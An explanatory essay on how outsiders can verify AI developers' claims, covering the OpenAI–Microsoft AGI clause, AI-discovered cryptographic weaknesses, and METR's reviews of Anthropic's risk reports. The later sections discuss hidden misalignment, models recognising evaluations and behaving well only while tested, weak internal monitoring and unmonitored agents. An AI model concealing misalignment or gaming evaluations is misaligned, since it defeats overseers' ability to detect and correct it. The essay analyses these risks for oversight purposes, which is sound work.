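- Its exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, would last "until" AGI.

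Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself. The Decoder had reported that the earlier contract barred it from doing so until 2030.

In OpenAI's summary, the panel only checks a declaration that OpenAI has already made, although GeekWire wrote that the panel would now make the declaration itself. The summary describes no way for Microsoft or anyone else to ask the panel to rule on a system that OpenAI had chosen not to declare. It also does not say who within OpenAI would decide whether to declare AGI, and OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer contains the sentence that gave the decision to the board. Neither company explained how they would choose the panel's experts, and Transformer noted that the definition the panel would use was unclear.

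In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it and Microsoft issued a statement to reassure people that their deal still held, saying that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). This confirmed that the contract contained a definition, but the companies did not publish it. The court exhibit shows the definition they agreed in 2019, which may not be the one the panel would have applied. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that the secrecy of the agreement and the sums at stake made a dispute almost inevitable.

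### Payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress"

The companies amended the deal again on 27 April 2026, two months after that statement. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. GeekWire, citing The Information, gave the cap as $38 billion. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

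The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was dead, "as far as I can tell". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read the phrase the same way, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called it "an apparent reference" to the clause. All three were interpreting the same sentence, so their agreement provides little extra evidence. The inference is almost certainly right about the payments, which continue whatever OpenAI builds. AGI cannot end Microsoft's exclusive licence either, because Microsoft no longer has one. But the rule that Microsoft loses access to research methods once the panel verifies AGI may still be in force, because the April announcement covers only models and products.

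There is no public sign that OpenAI ever declared AGI under the contract or that the panel had any members, so nobody can say from experience whether the panel would have worked.

Doubts about the panel may have contributed to the change, but both companies also had commercial reasons. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google and wanted to sell through every cloud provider. According to analysts whom Foley quotes, Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI and working with Anthropic, and looser terms might calm regulators who feared that Microsoft was locking customers in. OpenAI gave up the chance that AGI would end its payments early in return for a limit on the total, and Microsoft accepted that limit but no longer had to worry about a declaration. OpenAI may also have been losing interest in the term AGI. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) found less emphasis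 on it in the principles that Altman published the day before the amendment than in the 2018 Charter.

### Three ways to handle a disputed status

The 2019 contract let OpenAI's board decide whether the company had achieved artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's staff knew its systems best, and the board's duty to the nonprofit's mission gave it some reason to put the public before investors. The board could also decide without showing secret models to outsiders. But OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, and some of its executives reportedly came to see the clause as a way to get better terms from Microsoft. The board might also have put off declaring a system that met the definition if OpenAI still needed Microsoft's money, and people outside the two companies would have had no obvious way to object.

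An independent panel makes a bad-faith declaration much less useful, but its independence depends on who appoints it. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one member and those two choose a third. That would have been a reasonable model here, though many of the people qualified to judge an advanced AI system work for OpenAI or its rivals. The panel would also have had to turn "most economically valuable work" into a list of tasks, with a standard of human performance for each, and those choices could decide the outcome before anyone ran a test. Unlike seismologists studying a nuclear test, the panel could examine an unreleased model only if OpenAI gave it access, and it would have needed that access for long enough to test the system. Even a careful verdict might have settled only what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other, leaving other companies and governments free to define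 artificial general intelligence differently.

The 2026 amendment mostly avoids the question. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stay the same whether or not OpenAI calls a system AGI. The new limits are dates and a sum of money, which an accountant can check. This is probably the best of the three designs for a commercial contract, because the companies mainly needed to know who would pay whom and for how long.

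The original exclusion was also meant to keep AGI under the nonprofit's control. The companies had given that up by October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's licence to models made after AGI. In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer called the end of exclusive nonprofit control over AGI a "poignant loss" for the public, although he thought the attorneys general of California and Delaware had won important concessions on safety and oversight. Two companies can reasonably cancel a consequence that affects only them, but the case for doing so is weaker when the consequence also protects other people. If a developer dropped the safeguards it had promised for a dangerous capability, that would remove the need to settle whether its model had crossed the threshold without making the model any less dangerous.

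## AI claims in cryptography: what outsiders could check and what they could not

OpenAI's definition of AGI left room for honest disagreement. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and shows who signed them, leaves less, because an attack on a code either works or fails. In 2026 Anthropic made two cryptographic claims that outsiders could check, one with an ordinary computer and the other with expert knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI then announced a more serious discovery but withheld the evidence from the public.

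### The origin of the seeds

Many of the digital signatures that secure websites rely on elliptic curves, defined by equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. Users share a few standard curves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its set in 2000, using numbers from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government.

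Anyone free to choose the value of b might choose one with a hidden weakness, so the standard used a seed, an arbitrary 160-bit number. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that a hash function scrambles the seed and the output fixes some of the curve's parameters. The standard's term for this was "verifiably at random", but outsiders could verify only the step from seed to curve. An agency that knew of a rare weakness could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

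The suspicion was reasonable because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator, as Cook points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) repeats the best available story, that an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas had hashed a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He could not remember the wording. NIST replied to a 2019 records request that it had no relevant documents, according to correspondence Weis published in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. In 2023 Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a prize for finding the wording.

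In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The NSA had generated the seeds with drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from a computer's clock.

Anyone can rerun the calculation. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock stood at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, which computers store as the number 871696354. Starting drand48 from that number and cutting its output into 20-byte pieces produces a series of candidate seeds. The 1,842nd is the one printed in the standard. Valsorda wrote his own program to do this, recovered the published seeds, and released the code.

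Luck cannot explain the match. Someone trying 10,000 seeds every second throughout 1997 and 1998 would have tried fewer than 2⁴⁰ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so the chance of hitting a particular one by accident is below one in 2¹²⁰. For claims like this, the answer itself serves as proof because it is hard to find but easy to check. Factoring is a simpler example. Whoever finds the two primes that multiply to a 270-digit number can publish them, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying them.

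In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to plant a backdoor that needed about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds to choose from. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, so even if the NSA had picked its second deliberately, and then picked among the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options. Valsorda concluded that this ruled out the technique. He could not explain why the calculation produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, but his allowance of 16 curves more than covers that gap.

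The calculation proves where the seeds came from, but not that Claude found the answer or how quickly it did so. Ten Anthropic employees claimed the prize, among them Steve Weis, who had made the records request. The solution is now public, so giving the puzzle to another model would no longer be a fair test. Outsiders still rely on Anthropic's account of the work's speed and independence.

### HAWK

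HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

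Halving a scheme's strength makes it far more than twice as easy to break, because cryptographers measure strength in bits and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Breaking one with 64 bits takes about 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Checking such a result usually means following a mathematical argument and estimating how many steps the attack would need at full size, so a reader without training cannot confirm it by running a short program. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Their withdrawal gives outsiders strong evidence that the result is correct, because the designers knew the scheme best and had the most to lose by conceding. The speed of the withdrawal suggests that the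 flaw was easy to recognise once pointed out, or that they had seen the work before publication.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack without putting users at risk. As with the seeds, the result is better established than the account of how the model reached it, because HAWK's designers could judge whether the attack worked but not how much of the thinking came from the researcher rather than the model.

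### The discovery in December

On 2 December 2026 the NSA advised operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography already in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the discoveries were theirs.

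Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

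A mathematical discovery, unlike a nuclear test, can stay entirely hidden inside the organisation that made it. The public then has to rely on the few parties that the company or government has told.

| Who | How they learned of the discovery | What they said in public |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | The companies reported it | It contributes to "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information |
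| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Its US partner told it through classified channels | It is "new" and "valid", with no immediate threat |
| Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare | "We were briefed on something" | Moving to post-quantum standards is urgent |

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that the companies also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and that Google had also reported progress, to a lesser extent. The British account comes from *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), and Prince's comes from *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

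These confirmations are not fully independent. The British agency heard from the Americans, who had heard from the companies, and its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, did not say whether his own staff had checked the mathematics. Prince did not say that he had seen any of it. The strength of the confirmations therefore depends heavily on whether the NSA tested the claim itself. It has the expertise, and it would be odd for Whitehouse to call the discovery valid if nobody in either government had checked it. The NSA also has a reason not to issue such a warning, since it reads foreign messages and may lose access when its targets improve their codes.

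The companies have more obvious reasons to exaggerate, because a frightening discovery is good advertising for their models. But they also said they had moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would be unlikely to take on such expensive work for a discovery they did not believe in. The weaknesses are very likely real.

### How bad, and in what?

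The official statements seemed to conflict. The NSA and two other US agencies said jointly that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA alone wrote of a significant threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be right, because spies already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today still threatens secrets that must be kept for twenty years. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

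Outsiders had to infer which algorithms were weak. Valsorda, whose December post Tsai quotes, thought that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, and that the older RSA system might still work as a stopgap. Because the NSA had mentioned no advance in quantum computers, he reasoned that the attack probably ran on ordinary ones. Prince went further and advised treating anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves as at risk. No official has confirmed either view, and Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms.

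If Valsorda is right, the weak curves include P-256, whose seed he had helped to clear of suspicion seven weeks earlier. The two findings would be compatible, because the NSA could have innocently chosen a curve that was weaker than anyone knew. Bitcoin's signatures also depend on elliptic curves, and bitcoin owners could not tell from the joint statement whether their coins were in danger. The day after the NSA's warning, somebody moved coins from four wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year to newer, more secure address formats.

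Experts without access also could not determine how great the danger was. In October, before the warning, the cryptographer Matthew Green predicted that AI might far outdo people at breaking codes. Schneier (2026) was more optimistic in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* because he trusted the large safety margins that cryptographers build in. The December news supports Green's prediction, but nobody can say how strongly without knowing what the models found.

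### Could the companies prove it safely?

In principle, a company can prove that it can break a code without revealing how. An outsider could create a new key and challenge the company to forge a signature with it, and a valid forgery would be convincing. But this works only if the attack is practical against full-size keys, which by VandeHei's account it is not yet. The company could use a much shorter key instead, but every hostile government would then learn which algorithm to study.

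More modestly, the companies could publish a hash of the secret research papers. The hash would reveal nothing now, but if the companies later released the papers, anyone could use it to check whether they had been changed since. The joint statement does not mention a hash or give a date for releasing the evidence.

Anthropic's claims about the seeds and HAWK both held up, which offers some reassurance, but it could publish those results because they endangered nobody. The same is true of its 30 November research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum schemes. Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the quantum attack proposed in that research would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use. Outsiders can therefore check Anthropic's honesty mainly on results that do little harm, and have to rely on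 that record when it makes claims about more dangerous ones.

How much proof people need depends on what they are deciding. Quantum computers were already a good reason to replace old cryptography before December, so an organisation that hurries and later finds the warning exaggerated has lost little. Whitehouse kept Britain's 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, but said it was not optional. He told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, since reputable services and automatic updates would handle the change. New legal limits on research would need stronger evidence, because the losses would be large if the danger turned out to be small.

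### The NSA's request to stop

On 3 December the New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

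Accounts of what happened next differ. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Reuters reported the same day that they had, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's at a near standstill since November (Faisal 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). Reuters was more specific, but it relied on two unnamed people. In their joint statement, the companies defended their testing and cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing research, but did not mention a pause.

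Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks a company that finds a flaw in a system people use should disclose it carefully and give them time to replace the system. But she thinks slowing the research itself would be a mistake, because people come to trust codes that survive open attack, and nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that business.

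She is right that a pause in America does not stop researchers elsewhere. But according to VandeHei, intelligence officials also worried that China might steal the companies' work. A pause does help with that, because China can't steal results the companies haven't produced. It also means that defenders learn of other weaknesses later, perhaps after an adversary does, so a short pause to secure the findings is easier to justify than an open-ended one.

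*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the NSA was also considering permanent rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI. The NSA would also see significant findings first. These rules might keep dangerous methods from spreading, but they would leave fewer people able to test claims by the companies and the NSA. The agency could partly offset that loss by clearing a few university cryptographers to examine the evidence and publish a verdict without revealing the method.

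## Anthropic's claims of low risk and METR's outside reviews

Anthropic already lets a few outsiders read confidential evidence about the dangers of its models and publish their conclusions. Since October 2025, the company has argued in a series of reports that Claude is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has read nonpublic versions of them. HAWK's designers could tell within a day that Anthropic's attack on their signature scheme worked, but a claim of low risk takes much longer to assess because it depends partly on what a model would do in situations nobody has tried.

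### The risk report of August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second full risk report, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). It assesses the models the company had up to 15 July, including some it had not released. Anthropic considers three dangers: a model might act against its developers' intentions where the stakes are high; AI might do so much research that its abilities grow faster than anyone can make them safe; and people might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic rates known weapons separately from novel ones.

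Two of the risk ratings rose between February and August, though neither went above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. Misalignment went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known weapons rose retroactively because Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The summary treats the August rating for automated research, "low", as unchanged, although METR's review of the February report gives the earlier rating as "very low".

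The gap in the classifier shows how a safety claim can be wrong without anyone lying. For eleven months Anthropic overestimated one of its safeguards, and people outside the company had even less chance of noticing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes other lapses that the company disclosed, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. These admissions are some evidence of candour, since a company that only wanted to reassure people would have left them out. But readers cannot tell what the company did leave out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a September essay that although its reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cited this to support the view that a report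 can be long without being complete.

### The argument about misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Anthropic makes eight claims, with varying confidence, to argue that misalignment is unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

| | What Anthropic claims in the August report |
|---|---|
| 1 | Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly |
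| 2 | The expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown is very unlikely |
| 4 | The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent or limit a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to do so for the kind in claim 3 |
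| 7 | The company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong |
| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low |

A model could cause this kind of catastrophe only if it were able to do serious harm, inclined to do it, and able to get past the safeguards. Anthropic argues that each of these is unlikely, so its conclusion could still hold if one of those claims is wrong. The safeguards include monitoring what models do inside the company, restricting what they can access, and having people review code changes.

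The protection is weakest against a model that is misaligned nearly everywhere and hides it. Anthropic is only "somewhat" confident that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in that case, so it relies mostly on claims 1 and 3, which are that the model lacks the ability and almost certainly isn't misaligned in this way.

Anthropic gives four grounds for claim 3. Earlier models did not turn out to have hidden misalignment of this kind. Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment suggested that it was somewhat unlikely to arise unnoticed in the real models. Anthropic also examined how it had trained these models, and it tested their behaviour. It says each ground makes severe hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", yet it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

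That step is legitimate if the grounds are reasonably independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience with earlier models suggests a 1 in 10 chance of hidden misalignment. If the behavioural tests would detect it two times in three and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 28. But a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. If the tests would therefore detect misalignment only one time in five, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 1 in 12. Earlier models may also have passed because they recognised the tests, in which case the 1 in 10 figure is too low. Anthropic lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its argument. It also admits that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

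The report includes a review by Claude. Claude might well find a mistake in the reasoning, but its approval is poor evidence that the risk is low, since a misaligned model would also have a reason to approve.

When Anthropic raised the rating to "low", it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Outsiders can therefore learn more from the change about the company's confidence than about how dangerous its models had become. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that AI companies' safety claims are generally too high-level and imprecise for anybody to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders should spend less effort checking such claims and more producing their own evidence.

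### METR's first reviews

METR's first review covered a pilot report in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

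METR (2025) received the drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic also gave METR an internal review by its own stress-testing team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR accepted the risk rating but doubted parts of the argument, and Anthropic released METR's review with the report. METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. This caveat was important because Anthropic, the company under review, supplied most of the confidential material.

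In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had an unredacted copy, and it raised issues with the strength of the report's reasoning. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too. METR published both reviews with an account of the differences, so readers could see what had changed in response to criticism.

### The survey of sixteen employees

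METR was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued there that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. Its models already scored near the top of most of its autonomy tests, so those tests couldn't show how much further the models' abilities went. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

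METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was too small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random and all of them had said that the model couldn't do a researcher's job, up to 17 percent of the whole research staff could still have disagreed, at 95 percent confidence. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions and to how few gradations the answers allowed, which matters because a respondent might think a model can do most of a job but not all of it.

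People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had slowed them down by about 19 percent. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the experiment still shows that people can badly misjudge their own productivity.

Anthropic also mistakenly counted one person's blank answer as a no. The survey had only sixteen respondents, so a single answer carried much more weight than it would in a large survey. Outside review is useful for catching errors like this, which readers could not have spotted from the published summary.

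METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had focused on whether AI could *fully* automate research, and had overlooked that AI might speed up the development of more dangerous systems long before it could replace the researchers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. By the time of the review, METR also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. This reasoning was sensible for a model that many people were already using, but it would help much less with a model that only Anthropic's employees can use, because there would be no public experience to draw on.

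### The October verdict on misalignment

METR had less to work with when it reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. Even an unused veto might make a reviewer more cautious, although this review is blunt enough to suggest that the veto had little effect.

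METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But Jurkovic and colleagues thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

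METR's agreement therefore relies most on the first of the eight claims. This is a reasonable basis for judging the models of July 2026, but it weakens as models become more capable. If Anthropic made the same argument about a much more capable model, METR's reason for accepting the conclusion might no longer hold, even if the alignment test results were just as good.

Anthropic's redactions made its safeguards look better to the public than they did to METR. Some of the examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving them out, since a detailed account of how monitoring fails would help an attacker.

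### Had the models crossed the threshold?

On 5 November METR published two more documents. In the shorter one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This time METR had read the private version of the report and much other internal data. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material.

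As reworded in April, the threshold concerned AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

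The public sentence gave Anthropic's best guess accurately but left out how close it was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. A threshold turns an uncertain quantity into a yes or no, and when the estimate is this close, the company's answer depends on very small differences in measurement. Early warnings are meant to prompt precautions before the danger arrives, so it would be reasonable to act when the threshold has plausibly been crossed, without waiting for certainty.

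### Eleven weeks inside the company

The longer document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, rather than an assessment of Anthropic's argument. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company.

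Brinsa adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models and learned when each one became available to most employees. The dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR found the access better than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so its estimate relies on the company's records and what staff told it.

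Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The measurements behind it varied a good deal.

| Measure | How many times faster |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
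| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff's average estimate of their own speed-up | About 12 |

The index combines many benchmark results into one score. Its confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects what the benchmarks alone can establish. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

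The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, where staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence, and it also measures something different. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try many more ideas. But an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait for a long training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

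METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI, since hiring or more computing power could also have sped up progress. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic was progressing exactly twice as fast as before, attributing 80 percent of the increase to AI would put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.8, slightly below the threshold. If it was progressing three times as fast, the factor would be 2.6. The answer also depends on which earlier period, or which hypothetical world without AI help, is used as the baseline. After eleven weeks of unusually good access, METR had still not settled which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

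### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep its confidential information from helping rival developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

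METR relayed Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

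This is a better reason than it may first appear, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a guide to achieving it would make matters worse, and rivals would certainly read one. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over those rivals. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed, because everyone who could compare the deleted passages with the explanation either works at Anthropic or is bound to keep its secrets.

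The missing evidence might not have resolved the matter. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss. When evidence clearly supports one conclusion, an honest summary is almost as good as the original, but other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently.

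Redaction had mattered much less in the spring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR could say then that, except where noted, nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions. One likely reason for the difference is that a company's pace and methods for improving its models are closer to its trade secrets than its methods for supervising its agents.

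Cotra had set out a standard for this kind of work six weeks before the November assessment. She accepts that outside scientists will usually have to trust an evaluator such as METR not to lie, but she thinks they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions instead of having to trust its judgment. She says a careful reader could interpret the results of METR's earlier investigation into an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment could not interpret its results that well.

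Some readers drew large conclusions from it anyway. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, perhaps less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit an obstacle. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with very different forecasts, and the redactions make it harder for others to narrow that range.

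### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

Anthropic concluded that the models it had by July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, which is probably right. METR reached the same view about both misalignment and automated research, and gave its own reasons. But a company can easily quote METR's agreement as if it were approval of the whole report.

Anthropic's published argument does not establish that conclusion. METR said so explicitly about the February section on automated research, and its October review found the case against misalignment far too weak to support much confidence. An inadequate argument can have a true conclusion, but people who rely on the argument will have no warning when the conclusion stops being true. This is especially dangerous when a company updates its reports every few months to cover more capable models.

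The remaining evidence is weak, and readers also cannot check much of it. The redacted material might support Anthropic's view, METR's, or neither. Readers who trust METR have good reason to believe that the July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but others have only the public version of Anthropic's case and whatever they can learn by using the released models. The reviews' value to the public therefore depends a great deal on METR's independence.

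### The case for evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. Because a promise to go slower is hard to verify from outside, he proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared this with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to granting this access whatever its competitors did, as Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

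This arrangement has clear advantages over sending a reviewer a finished report. An evaluator who works in the office can ask for data that the report omits, by oversight or by choice. Staff may mention a problem in conversation that would never have reached a formal document. The arrangement also addresses Amodei's admission that Anthropic decides what goes into its reports.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR's team had started work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to several other organisations. It had signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The company said it did not publish everything itself because of security and commercial confidentiality.

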